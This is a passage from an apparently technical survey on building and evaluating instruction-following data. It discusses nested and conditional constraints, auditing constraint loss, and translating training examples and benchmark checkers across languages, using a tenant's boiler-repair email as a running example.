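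But scope is not the only difference between the two kinds of task. The flat tasks come from a separate run of the software, so they don't contain the same constraints as the scoped tasks, and their constraints are in prose instead of bullets. A rule such as "write in capital letters" is also harder to follow for a whole document than for one section, and a tenth of the score on scoped tasks is for reproducing the outline. The comparison shows that the two kinds of task differ a lot in difficulty, but not how much of the difference comes from scope.

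Their test of judge models is more convincing because it used the same answers throughout. Human annotators had checked 305 answers, each against a single constraint, and found 78 violations. Gemma 4 31B found only 10 of these when given the full request and the whole document, but 33 when given a short request and only the passage that the constraint applied to. It wrongly rejected three good answers with the full input and six with the shorter one. If a list doesn't record which passage a constraint applies to, the developer can't select that passage for the judge.

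In IFHierBench, tasks are harder when constraints are nested, meaning that they apply to parts within parts. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint, by number of nesting levels.

| Model | No nesting | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |

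The deeper prompts also tend to have more constraints, so nesting is not the only cause. Mao and Chen's example without nesting has one constraint, while their example with three levels has at least six. GPT-5.5 met 59.8% of individual constraints at one level and 66.9% at three, so its further decline in the table probably comes from the longer lists.

Constraints on parts of a text are easier in LIFT but harder in IFHierBench, probably because the layouts differ. LIFT gives each section a heading and its own block of constraints, so a strong model can treat it as a small separate task. IFHierBench puts lists inside nested data fields, where a mistake in an outer field fails everything inside it. Both results suggest that removing an instruction's scope changes the task, so a developer shouldn't expect similar scores with and without it.

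### Order and conditions

Researchers have studied the other connections since at least 2024, when Wen, Ke and colleagues presented the test set ComplexBench in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. They distinguish three ways of combining constraints. With "and", all of them apply at once. In a "chain", the model has to complete several tasks in order. In a "selection", a condition determines which constraints apply. These types can also be nested inside one another.

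One of their selections asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese. For the *Mona Lisa*, only the Chinese requirement applies. A flat list that required both languages would be contradictory, and a filter might discard a good request.

GPT-4 met 88% of the requirements in "and" instructions, 77% in chains, 77% in selections, and 68% in instructions that combined chains and selections. The scoring accounts for part of the drop, because an answer that takes the wrong branch also fails every question about that branch. This scoring is stricter than averaging, but it matched people's judgments of paired answers slightly more often (61%, against 57% for averaging).

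Wen and colleagues also counted the combinations in 600 real instructions from a chat service. Instructions from individual users were mostly simple, while those from businesses more often had conditions and nesting. A flat list therefore does less damage to requests like the tenant's than to a company's customer service rules.

Order is still difficult for newer models. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software, the agents complied with 46.7% of "then" relations, compared with 58.1% of "and" relations and 64.0% of priorities.

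Training data can keep these connections if the developer stores the constraints as a tree instead of a list. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, do this and also adapt the reward. For a condition, only the branch that applies counts. For a sequence, each failure reduces the reward for all later steps by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

reward = (g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + gₘaₘ) / m, where gⱼ = λ^(number of failures before step j)

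Here aⱼ is 1 if the answer completes step j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the email should describe the fault, give the dates and then ask for a repair, but it leaves out the fault. A simple average gives 2/3. With λ = 0.5, the reward is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3.

The benefit is hard to see on standard tests. One 7B model rose from 61.7 to 71.5 on IFEval with the full method, and to 69.1 without the tree-structured data. But all the constraints in an IFEval prompt apply at once, so the test doesn't measure whether a model has learned to follow steps in order or to apply a constraint only when a condition is met.

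### How small losses add up

A step that rarely loses a constraint can still damage many instructions. Suppose that splitting, recomposition and translation each preserve any given constraint with a probability of 0.97, and that all losses are independent of each other. The tenant has five constraints, so there are 15 chances to lose one. The probability that all five survive all three steps is:

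0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63

Only 63% of such instructions are complete. With 13 constraints, about the average in RECAST, the figure is 30% (0.97³⁹).

Losses are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a message may drop several constraints together. In the extreme case, where each step loses either all five constraints or none, 91% of instructions would stay complete (0.97³). The true figure is likely between 63%, which assumes independence, and 91%. The probability of loss also varies between constraints, since a ban is easier to drop unnoticed than a word limit.

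A check against the list can catch only the losses from recomposition. Even if TCIA's loop caught all of them, the losses from splitting and translation would remain, and by the same calculation 74% of instructions would be complete (0.97¹⁰). Comparing the final text with the user's message covers all three steps.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Developers can measure the actual damage by drawing a random sample of finished instructions and having people compare them with the original requests. If reviewers find 12 damaged instructions among 300, the estimate is 4%. A common formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is:

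(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson score interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. In a dataset of 100,000, that means between 2,300 and 6,900 damaged instructions. Checking 1,200 instructions and finding 48 damaged would give a range of 3.0% to 5.3%, which is roughly half as wide for four times the work.

A dataset can contain damaged instructions even if a sample from it has none. If 1% of all instructions were damaged, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so an error-free sample of that size is compatible with a damage rate of up to about 1%. For a sample of 50, the limit is about 6%.

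The damage rate for one type of instruction can also be much higher than the average. If all 12 damaged instructions are among the 60 in the sample that contain a condition, the rate for that group is 20%. Developers who suspect such a problem should draw a separate sample from the group.

Reviewers should read the user's message and note its constraints before they see the model's list, because a plausible list makes omissions easy to miss. Ideally, two people should review each item. For *IF-RewardBench*, a test of judge models, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators decide whether answers met each constraint. Their initial agreement was only 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, so one person's count contains errors.

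Published reviews vary a great deal in what they cover:

| Dataset | What people reviewed | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealInstruct | GPT-4's splits | All 302 test requests | Reviewers changed 42.4% |
| IF-RewardBench | Constraint lists, mostly from models | All | Reviewers corrected the errors they found |
| IFHierBench | GPT-5.4's output in three preparation steps | 10% per step | Over 90% correct in each step |
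| RECAST | Choice of the best rewritten instruction | A sample of unstated size | Reviewers agreed with the models in 94.6% of cases |

Guo and colleagues mention completeness as a criterion when they describe their method, but the reviewers and the models that voted judged only clarity and fluency. The high figure for RECAST is therefore not evidence that the instructions are complete.

The IFHierBench figure is more relevant, but it is less reassuring than it looks. If each of the three steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right for only 73% of prompts. The sample was probably also small. IFEval, the source of the requests, has 541 prompts, so a 10% sample would contain 54. Finding 49 of those correct would be compatible with a true accuracy between 80% and 96%.

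### Tracing an error to its step

An audit is more useful if it also shows where the errors come from. For this, developers need to keep the original message and the output of every step under one identifier. Mao and Chen, for example, have the model list every constraint that it removes from a request, word for word, so that a reviewer can check the removal. With such records, a missing ban on legal threats is easy to trace:

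| Step | Record for the ban |
|---|---|
| Original message | "don't threaten legal action" |
| Split | Constraint 4: Do not threaten legal action |
| Deliberate changes | None |
| Recomposition | Missing |
| Coverage check | "Yes", after one attempt |

The split was correct, but recomposition dropped the ban and the check missed the omission, so rewriting the splitting prompt would not help. If the row for deliberate changes contained "removed by the search", the omission would not be an error.

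For each constraint, the record should include the source, which is either the wording in the user's message or the database entry the software took it from. It should also state which part of the answer the constraint applies to, and any order or condition. For each step, the developer needs the name and version of the model, the prompt, the settings and the number of retries to be able to tell whether a cluster of errors began with a new model version.

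The record should also include discarded items. Goldstein and colleagues save failed items to a separate file and report that the flat-task version of their test lost 10% of its topics, the short-document version 15% and the long-document version 34%. If the long documents that failed were also the most complicated, the remaining ones make the test easier than intended, and auditing only the finished instructions would not reveal this.

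## Translating training examples without breaking the task

Most instruction data is in English. The cheapest way to get it in another language is to run every field of every example through a translation system, but the translated examples can be fluent and still teach a model the wrong thing. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) studies this problem using a cleaned version of the Alpaca data converted into 50 European languages and regional varieties. The examples keep Alpaca's three fields: instruction, input (often empty) and output.

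Direct translation can remove the task from a training example. In one example, the instruction is to correct the sentence "You was late to the party". The direct French translation, "Tu étais en retard à la fête", has no mistake, so the input and output are identical. A model trained on this example learns to correct a text by repeating it. To keep the exercise, someone has to put a comparable mistake into the French sentence, as Sant and colleagues do with "Tu était". Rebuilding an example in this way to preserve its task, constraints and difficulty, even if the wording changes, is called localisation.

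### Six ways to break an example

Sant and colleagues distinguish six kinds of example that are damaged when every field is translated. The table pairs a case from their paper with a condition the tenant might set in the boiler request.

| What the task depends on | Case from EuroAlpaca | Condition in the tenant's request |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar or spelling of the original language | "You was late" loses its mistake in French | "Correct my draft: 'The boiler have been broken'" |
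| Length, letters or sounds | "Dress", a five-letter word from d to s, becomes "vestido" in Spanish | "Keep it under 120 words" |
| Idioms and culture | "It's raining cats and dogs" makes no sense in literal Danish | "Say that the heaters cost us an arm and a leg" |
| Text that must stay exact | The keywords of a database query turn into Albanian | "Quote the message on the display, LOW WATER" |
| Fixed labels | The answer "True" becomes "Es cierto" in Spanish | "Start the subject line with URGENT or ROUTINE" |
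| The languages named in the task | An English-to-French exercise ends up entirely in Welsh | "Write it in English, my landlord speaks no Polish" |

Only the word limit is in the tenant's actual message, but it is enough to ruin the example. Suppose the English email has 104 words. If the target language needs 20% more words, the translation has about 125, and the model learns from an email that exceeds the limit. An exact word count is even easier to break, because it fails whether the translation is longer or shorter.

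Translating the fields separately can also make them inconsistent. In the Spanish version of the true-or-false example, the options in the instruction are "verdadera o falsa", but the output is "Es cierto" ("it's true"), which is natural Spanish but isn't one of the options.

The six types don't cover formality, which affects the tenant's tone. German, French and Spanish have formal and informal words for "you", while English has only one. A system that translates the email without seeing the instruction could use the informal word for the landlord, which would not fit the "polite but firm" tone.

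### Deciding what to translate

EuroAlpaca's pipeline has five steps, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, makes most of the decisions.

1. Gemma labels the task, for example as summarisation or coding, and the subject area.
2. It decides whether translation can preserve the task or whether the example needs rebuilding. Fixed rules can overrule it, for instance when the task involves rhymes or spelling. If in doubt, Gemma should choose rebuilding.
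3. For examples that go to translation, it decides field by field whether to translate or keep the English original. If in doubt, it should translate.
4. NLLB, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, translates the chosen fields. Gemma rebuilds the other examples in the target language.
5. Gemma reads each finished example as a whole and repairs contradictions, literal translations, text in the wrong language and answers that don't fit the instruction.

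The 51,760 English examples divided as follows:

| Treatment | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translate every field | 27,946 | 54.0% |
| Translate, but keep at least one field unchanged | 12,726 | 24.6% |
| Rebuild | 11,088 | 21.4% |

English grammar and spelling account for 42.3% of the rebuilt examples, constraints on letters or characters for 21.4%, and word or line counts for 9.5%. Rhymes, idioms, wordplay and memory aids make up most of the rest. Alpaca contains many such short language exercises, so the share that needs rebuilding may well be lower among requests people typed for their own purposes.

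In the second step, Gemma is supposed to rebuild examples with exact letter counts and those whose English output already violates a strict word limit. The 104-word email for the tenant is within its limit, so Gemma might send it to translation, where NLLB would translate it without taking the limit into account. The final check could still catch a translation that is too long, since Gemma is instructed to enforce explicit constraints. The list of constraints in its prompt, however, includes formats, numbers of items and required words but not length, and Gemma has to answer without reasoning first. A small program that counts the words would be more reliable and take almost no compute.

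Keeping whole fields in English also protects more text than necessary. In one Icelandic example, the model has to fill a gap in a sentence, and the gap marker must stay unchanged. The pipeline therefore keeps the entire sentence in English, so an Icelandic instruction comes with an English exercise. Similarly, the tenant's email might stay in English just because it quotes "LOW WATER". Protecting only those two words and translating the rest would be better. The final check can repair some of these cases, because it allows foreign text only where the task requires it.

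Rebuilding doesn't guarantee a correct example either. Sant and colleagues present a rebuilt Catalan haiku as an example that keeps the form, but its lines have four, seven and four syllables instead of the usual five, seven and five.

### What the sorting achieved

To test the data, Sant and colleagues trained four small models that could already follow instructions, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Tiny Aya Global, Phi-4-mini, Ministral 3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. For every model and language, they trained one copy on directly translated data, one on the sorted data before the final check, and one on the finished data. This came to 600 training runs.

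They measured instruction following with versions of IFEval in all 50 languages. They also compared open-ended answers in 36 languages with reference answers, using ROUGE-L for shared wording and BERTScore for similar meaning. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Training data | Instruction following | Shared wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.309 | 0.124 | 0.835 |
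| Direct translation | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.860 |
| Sorted, before the final check | 0.312 | 0.207 | 0.862 |
| Sorted, after the final check | 0.349 | 0.223 | 0.870 |

Direct translation cut instruction following by 30%, yet both similarity scores rose. Both can happen because a 125-word email that breaks the word limit may still share almost all its wording with a good 104-word one, and so score well on similarity. A developer who measured only similarity would have concluded that direct translation works.

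Models trained on the finished data scored higher than those trained on direct translations in all 200 combinations of model and language, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain over the original models was smaller and uneven. Tiny Aya rose from 0.421 to 0.499, which accounts for nearly half of the average gain, while Llama rose only from 0.305 to 0.310. Before the final check, training on the sorted data left the average score barely above that of the original models, so its main benefit at that stage was avoiding a drop in scores.

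It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from preserving the task. Direct translation used only NLLB, a small translation model. The sorted examples also used Gemma 4, which writes much better: it wrote a fifth of them and corrected the rest in the final check. No version had Gemma simply translate every field, so the effect of the stronger model can't be separated from the effect of preserving the task.

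A better translator would probably avoid much of the damage from direct translation with NLLB. For the older Okapi dataset, ChatGPT translated Alpaca into 26 languages. On the 17 languages that Sant and colleagues could compare, models trained on Okapi scored 0.377 for instruction following, and models trained on EuroAlpaca scored 0.397. That gap of 0.020 is far smaller than the 0.132 between EuroAlpaca and direct translation with NLLB. However, the two comparisons cover different languages, and Okapi's are mostly large ones that are easier to translate.

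The experiment also used only one training run for each combination of model, language and dataset. Gemma sorted the examples, rebuilt them and checked the results, so how well it handles Latgalian, Lombard or Friulian limits the quality of the examples in those languages. Sant and colleagues inspected only a small sample of the output by hand and give no error rate, so we don't know how many of the rebuilt examples are sound.

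In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) use translation, and regeneration for tasks that translation can't handle, to produce 502,818 examples across five European languages. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) describes a competition entry that used EuroAlpaca as extra training data, and reports higher semantic similarity in all 27 languages of one test. This is weak evidence about constraints, because direct translation also raised semantic similarity.

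### Writing new answers in the target language

Bactrian-X, a dataset from 2023, pairs translated instructions with answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote directly in the target language. On the 20 languages it shares with EuroAlpaca, models trained on Bactrian-X scored 0.401 for instruction following, compared with 0.385 for models trained on EuroAlpaca. The difference is small but striking, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than Gemma 4.

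Sant and colleagues suggest that writing the answers directly may explain the result. This makes sense because the teacher model has the constraints in its input as it writes. If the tenant's instruction is in German, the teacher can write to the limit of fewer than 120 words in German, and no later translation lengthens the email.

Writing a new answer can make an example usable even when translation has damaged the instruction. A direct German translation of "list words that rhyme with cat" asks for rhymes with "Katze". The translated answer starts with "Fledermaus" and "Ratte", which don't rhyme with it, but a German-speaking teacher could answer "Tatze, Matratze". If translation removes the mistake from the French grammar exercise, the teacher can reply that the sentence is already correct. That is a sound example, though it no longer teaches the model to correct anything. An exercise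 in translating from English is harder to repair once the English sentence has itself been translated.

Versions of the same example also become less alike across languages. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.800 for Bactrian-X and 0.860 for EuroAlpaca. This matters to a developer who wants to compare languages on the same material, but much less to one who only needs good German examples.

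If a teacher model writes the answers, the choice of teacher matters. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, had ten models produce training data in six languages and trained 240 smaller models on it. They gave each teacher a score, where 0 is average, that combines the quality of its data with the results of the models trained on it.

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 |
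| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.706 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.595 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.469 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.356 |

Size did not significantly predict a teacher's score. It may still help, since only nine models had a known size and the larger models did better within both the Gemma and the Llama family. But a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters outscored a Llama model with 70 billion, so picking the largest available model is a poor rule.

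Miranda and colleagues also compared three ways of using a teacher. It can write both the request and the answer, translate an English request and answer it, or answer an existing request in the target language. They recommend having the teacher write both for German, and using either of the other two methods for Arabic and Indonesian, where the existing examples for a teacher to imitate are probably worse. But the results vary a lot between teachers. Answering existing Arabic requests was the best method for Gemma 3 27B (0.802) and by far the worst for Aya Expanse (-1.349). A developer should therefore try a small batch with the intended teacher first.

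The tests in this study covered cultural knowledge, maths and general chat, but did not check word counts or required phrases. So a high-scoring teacher model may write natural Indonesian and still ignore the tenant's limit.

### Starting from local texts

Even a perfect translation keeps the topics of its English source. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this matters by training eight models on Spanish, Russian or Chinese examples written by native speakers, and on the same number of examples translated from English.

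The benefit of training on native rather than translated data depended on the test. On a question-answering test that requires extracting text from a passage, Llama 2 7B matched the expected answer exactly in 30.3% of cases after training on native data and in about 21% after training on translated data. On a translated multiple-choice exam, the two kinds of data gave similar results.

Translating native examples into English and back adds translation errors but keeps the local content. On a Chinese exam, models trained on these round-trip examples beat models trained on translated English data in all ten comparisons. On a Russian test, they did better in only six of ten. Missing local knowledge can therefore do more harm than translation errors, at least on tests of knowledge. But a round trip would still break a grammar exercise by removing the mistake the model is supposed to correct.

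Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *MURI*, keep native text in the answers. They take a document originally written in, say, Welsh, translate it into English, have an English-language model generate an instruction that it might answer, and translate that instruction into Welsh. The original document serves as the answer. This form of instruction back-translation produced 1.7 million examples in 194 languages.

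The method preserves the wording of the answer, but the instruction can still be faulty. Native speakers of 13 languages rated 100 examples each, and the match between instruction and answer averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, the translator mixed in standard German, and 60% of the instructions didn't read as instructions. Köksal and colleagues removed every instruction that contained the word "summarize" or "translate", because many referred to a missing text.

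Translating through English also affects length limits. If the model was given an English translation of 115 words and wrote "in under 120 words", the German original could still have 125, so a program has to count the words in the original.

Training on native answers also didn't make small models write well. In ten low-resource languages, Köksal and colleagues trained models on up to 15,000 examples and had a judge model compare their answers with human-written ones. The model trained on MURI won 0.7% of the comparisons, the one trained on the mostly translated Aya collection won 3.4%, and one trained on a mixture won 3.8%. Köksal and colleagues blame the old base model, which is plausible because all three results are very low. On a classification test in the same languages, the MURI model scored slightly higher than the Aya model (36.3% against 35.1%).

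Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-Cultural AI Systems*, translated only part of Updesh, their dataset of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages. They translated the maths and reasoning problems because they considered these to depend little on culture. They had a large model write the stories, dialogues and questions about culture using Wikipedia pages in the target language.

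Models trained on Updesh improved a great deal at translation but not at following precise constraints. The table shows the share of IFEval and IFBench prompts in Indian languages for which a model met every constraint.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | Phi-4 14B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | Phi-4 14B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Updesh | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
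| Bactrian-X | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Aya collection | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

No dataset raised either model's IFEval score. Chitale and colleagues point out that none of the datasets contains constraints such as word counts or character positions. Training on local content makes a model better at writing about local matters, but the model won't learn to stay under 120 words unless the instructions contain such limits.

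### Translationese

Translated text often follows the original too closely and sounds foreign even when it is grammatical. Linguists call this translationese. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a German sentence about amplifiers that becomes "the VTX amplifiers wait with an authenticity", because the German verb for "offer" contains the word for "wait".

Li and colleagues asked professional translators to mark unnatural passages in translations by GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024. On average, 45% of the documents translated from English to Chinese and 51% of those from German to English were unnatural in more than a fifth of the text. Asking GPT-4 to polish a finished translation cut its share of unnatural Chinese documents from 43% to 25%, but telling it to translate naturally didn't reliably help.

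Some of this unnaturalness comes from training. In a sample from a commonly used set of training translations, over a third of the examples were unnatural by the same standard. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the reference translations before training, the translators clearly preferred the resulting model's output. Removing the 20% of examples that were least predictable to a language model also improved naturalness and quality. These experiments used models trained to translate, so they don't show how translationese affects a model that writes emails, but the training method is the same.

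Polishing a translated example can make it violate its constraints. A polished German email may have more words than the draft, or may say "soon" instead of "this week". The length and the other conditions therefore need checking after the last edit.

*CroCo* (2026) reports that clumsy translation does less harm to preference pairs than to examples for imitation. Imitation training on translated data lowered the Italian score of a 9-billion-parameter model by up to 7.6 points, and English data lowered it by up to 4.7. With preference pairs, translated Italian data raised the score by 3.6 points, while English data lowered it by 0.7. Both answers in a pair contain the same kind of noise, so the model can still learn from the difference between them. This fails if translation removes the difference. If the 110-word and 150-word emails in a pair both grow by 20%, to 132 and 180 words, neither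 meets the tenant's limit.

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) edited the requests instead of the answers. They translated real users' English requests into 12 languages and had Gemma 3 27B rewrite them in three ways: to sound natural, to fit the local culture, or to be more difficult. Gemma then answered the new requests, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the answers. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on a general knowledge exam and on maths, and how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of a model trained on plain translations.

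| Requests | Knowledge | Maths | Preferred on hard chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5 | 56.2 | |
| Made natural | 53.1 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Adapted to the culture | 57.9 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Made more difficult | 54.5 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Half adapted, half difficult | 57.2 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

Natural wording alone helped with open-ended answers but made little difference on the exams. Changing the content helped much more. The difficult requests also led to answers about twice as long, and this extra training text may explain part of their effect. Mora and colleagues warn that judge models may be biased toward translationese, and they did not have people check the rankings.

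For data with a constraint list, cultural adaptation is the riskiest of the three rewrites. In an example from the paper, a question about Thanksgiving becomes one about Christmas in Germany, which is a reasonable question but a different one. A similar rewrite of the tenant's request might mention the tenant's legal right to pay less rent, which is close to the threat the tenant ruled out. The difficulty rewrite usually adds constraints, which follow much the same pattern across requests. As with Evol-Instruct, no filter checked whether the answers met the new constraints.

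### What ordinary translation checks miss

Developers usually check translations for fluency and fidelity, but an example can pass both checks even when translation has broken the task. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a careful check of translations into Wolof, a West African language with little digital text. Two native speakers rated 50 sentences from Google Translate for meaning and for the quality of the Wolof. Such ratings can reveal a bad translator, but because they cover single sentences, they don't show whether a whole answer still meets its word limit.

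Translating back into English is cheaper. Chitale and colleagues used it to check their reasoning problems and found high agreement with the originals. For language exercises, this check can be misleading. The useless German list of rhymes for "Katze" goes back into English as "bat, rat, hat", which matches the original exactly. A rebuilt list such as "Maus, Applaus" would get a low score, although it is the better example.

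Language-identification software catches a different error, answers written in the wrong language. Chitale and colleagues used it to find that their model often wrote Bengali instead of Assamese, a related language with a similar script. But it would also flag the English email that the tenant asked for in Polish, to send to a landlord who speaks no Polish. The constraint list therefore has to record the language of the answer separately from the language of the request, so that such examples aren't thrown away.

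## Translating tests and their checkers

A test item with a hard constraint consists of an instruction and a checker with its settings, such as a limit of 120 words or a keyword to search for. Developers have to adapt both to each language. If they translate only the instruction, the checker still applies English rules, and its mistakes affect the model's score.

Suppose a developer turns the tenant's request into test items in three languages, and adds two constraints that IFEval also uses:

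| Constraint | Language | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under 120 words | Japanese | Japanese puts no spaces between words, so a checker that counts words by spaces finds only a handful and passes an email of any length |
| Write the subject line in capitals | Hindi | The Hindi script has no capital letters, so no Hindi subject line can pass |
| Use the word "boiler" | Polish | The dictionary form is "kocioł", but "boiler breakdown" is "awaria kotła", so a search for "kocioł" finds nothing |

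The first error inflates models' scores and the other two lower them, so an average score can seem plausible even if several checkers are wrong.

### Counting in another language

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has separate checkers for Chinese and English. Its test contains 1,279 requests about images, with an average of three constraints each. Each type of constraint is labelled for English only, Chinese only or both, and the software picks only constraints that suit the language of the answer. Rules about capital letters, for instance, are for English only.

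To measure length, the English checker counts words separated by spaces, while the Chinese checker counts characters but treats a run of digits as one unit. So the date of the tenant's first report, 11月3日, counts as four units: the number 11, the character for "month", the number 3 and the character for "day".

When the unit of a length limit changes, the number must also change. A 120-word English email usually needs well over 120 characters in Chinese, so changing "words" to "characters" and keeping the number would make the constraint much stricter. Xiao and colleagues avoid this conversion by writing each constraint in the language of the answer from the start.

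They then had a model answer every request and kept only the requests whose answers passed all the checkers. As with ComplexIF, this removes some hard requests along with the impossible ones. It also removes checkers that reject everything, but not those that accept everything, such as the Japanese word count.

Qwen3-VL 8B met 79.0% of the constraints in Chinese and 78.6% in English. Reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples of the same kind raised these scores to 88.3% and 89.7%. The similar scores suggest that the checkers are equally strict in both languages, but they don't prove it, because the Chinese and English requests are not translations of each other.

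### Keywords and capital letters

Most multilingual tests start from IFEval's 541 English prompts. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, translated these into 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and kept 490. They give a Hindi example for each of four kinds of translation error:

| Error | English prompt | Hindi version |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete translation | Summarise a text about quantum physics in XML, in fewer than four sentences | Contains the text but not the request |
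| Literal wording | End with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and write nothing after "with" | The closing phrase no longer contains the word for "with" |
| Two words become one | Use the keywords "mom" and "mother" | Both keywords are "माँ" |
| Foreign text gets translated | Translate a Chinese sentence into German without using "heute" | The Chinese sentence is in Hindi, and the ban applies to the Hindi word for "today" |

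The last error makes the test too easy. A German answer that contains "heute" would pass, because the banned word is now Hindi.

A translated keyword may not match the translated prompt, even when each translation is correct. The checker's settings store keywords separately from the prompt, and a translation system may choose a different word when it has no sentence for context. For example, the system translated "cook" by itself as the word for a chef, although the prompt was about the activity, so Jayakumar and colleagues changed the English keyword to "cooking".

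Their general solution is to translate the keywords first, insert them into the English prompt, and then translate the rest. A program checks that every keyword is still in the translation, and someone reinserts any that are missing. This way, the prompt and the checker use the same keywords.

One native speaker per language reviewed the results. The reviewers accepted 440 of the 490 translations in Assamese, the fewest of any language, and all 490 in Malayalam. They also corrected between 5 and 61 of about 200 keyword items per language, with the most corrections in Sanskrit. Only 321 prompts were correct in all 14 languages.

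A matching keyword doesn't solve the problem of word endings. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of translation under constraints, uses a program to search for required terms. If the program doesn't find a term, a judge model decides whether the answer contains it in another grammatical form. This would accept "kotła" in a Polish email, but it relies on a judge for what was supposed to be a hard constraint.

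An English prompt that asks for an answer in capital letters implies that the answer will be in English. A Hindi translation loses this implication, so Jayakumar and colleagues added "Respond in English." to such prompts before translating them.

The item is now possible, but it also tests whether the model can switch languages. Scores on these constraints were 28 percentage points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points for the other groups of constraints. Some models answered in Hindi, while others switched to English but ignored the capitals. These items should have their own score, because a low score doesn't show that a model has trouble with capitals.

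### A careful review of half the item

Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, translated IFEval into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba with Google Translate. At least two native speakers per language then reviewed every prompt with a detailed rubric:

- The translation has to keep the meaning and the force of each constraint. "Do not use commas" must not become "try not to use commas".
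- Expressions such as "at least" and "exactly" have to match the English.
- Reviewers mark each constraint as "realized" if the prompt expresses it clearly, or "not applicable" if the language has no such feature.
- They record every correction, however small.

This is a good way to find the lost and distorted constraints that damage training data. But also according to the rubric, only the prompt of an item differs from the English version. If the keywords and closing phrases in the settings really stayed in English, a French email containing "chaudière" would fail a search for "boiler".

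The results are consistent with this suspicion. Qwen3 8B met all constraints in 87.6% of the English prompts, but only 61.5% of the French and 17.8% of the Yoruba prompts. In Yoruba, the models failed every item in the group that covers required closing phrases and quotation marks around the answer. Ojewale and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, but it could equally have happened because the checker looked for an English closing phrase in a Yoruba answer.

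### Localised against machine-translated tests

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to 30 languages. Professional translators corrected the output of Google Translate. Language models then replaced names, places and topics with local ones while keeping the constraints, and people reviewed any text that at least two of three models rejected. The team also adapted the checkers, for example to local punctuation.

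Gemma 2 9B was evaluated on both Marco-Bench-MIF and the test by Ojewale and colleagues. Its average across strict and loose scores for whole prompts and single constraints is about 2 points lower in French than in English on Marco-Bench-MIF, and 21 points lower on the other test. The prompts differ somewhat, but the model's ability in French is the same, so much of the larger drop probably comes from the test items or their checkers.

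Zeng and colleagues also compared localised prompts with plain machine translations for five languages. The table shows average scores for 25 models, in per cent.

| Language | Whole prompts, localised | Whole prompts, machine-translated | Single constraints, localised | Single constraints, machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
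| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 | 36.3 | 34.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, machine-translated data understates accuracy by 7–22%, but the averages show a much smaller effect. Machine translation lowers scores by about 1.5 to 2.5 points in Arabic, Chinese and Yoruba, and raises them by about one point in Malay. The only large gap is in the Spanish scores for single constraints, which is odd because the gap for whole prompts is in the opposite direction.

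Individual models vary more. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on the localised prompts, but GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower. Localisation also changes the topics, so not all of these differences come from translation errors. A developer who has only a machine-translated test can't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points.

### Dropping constraints or replacing them

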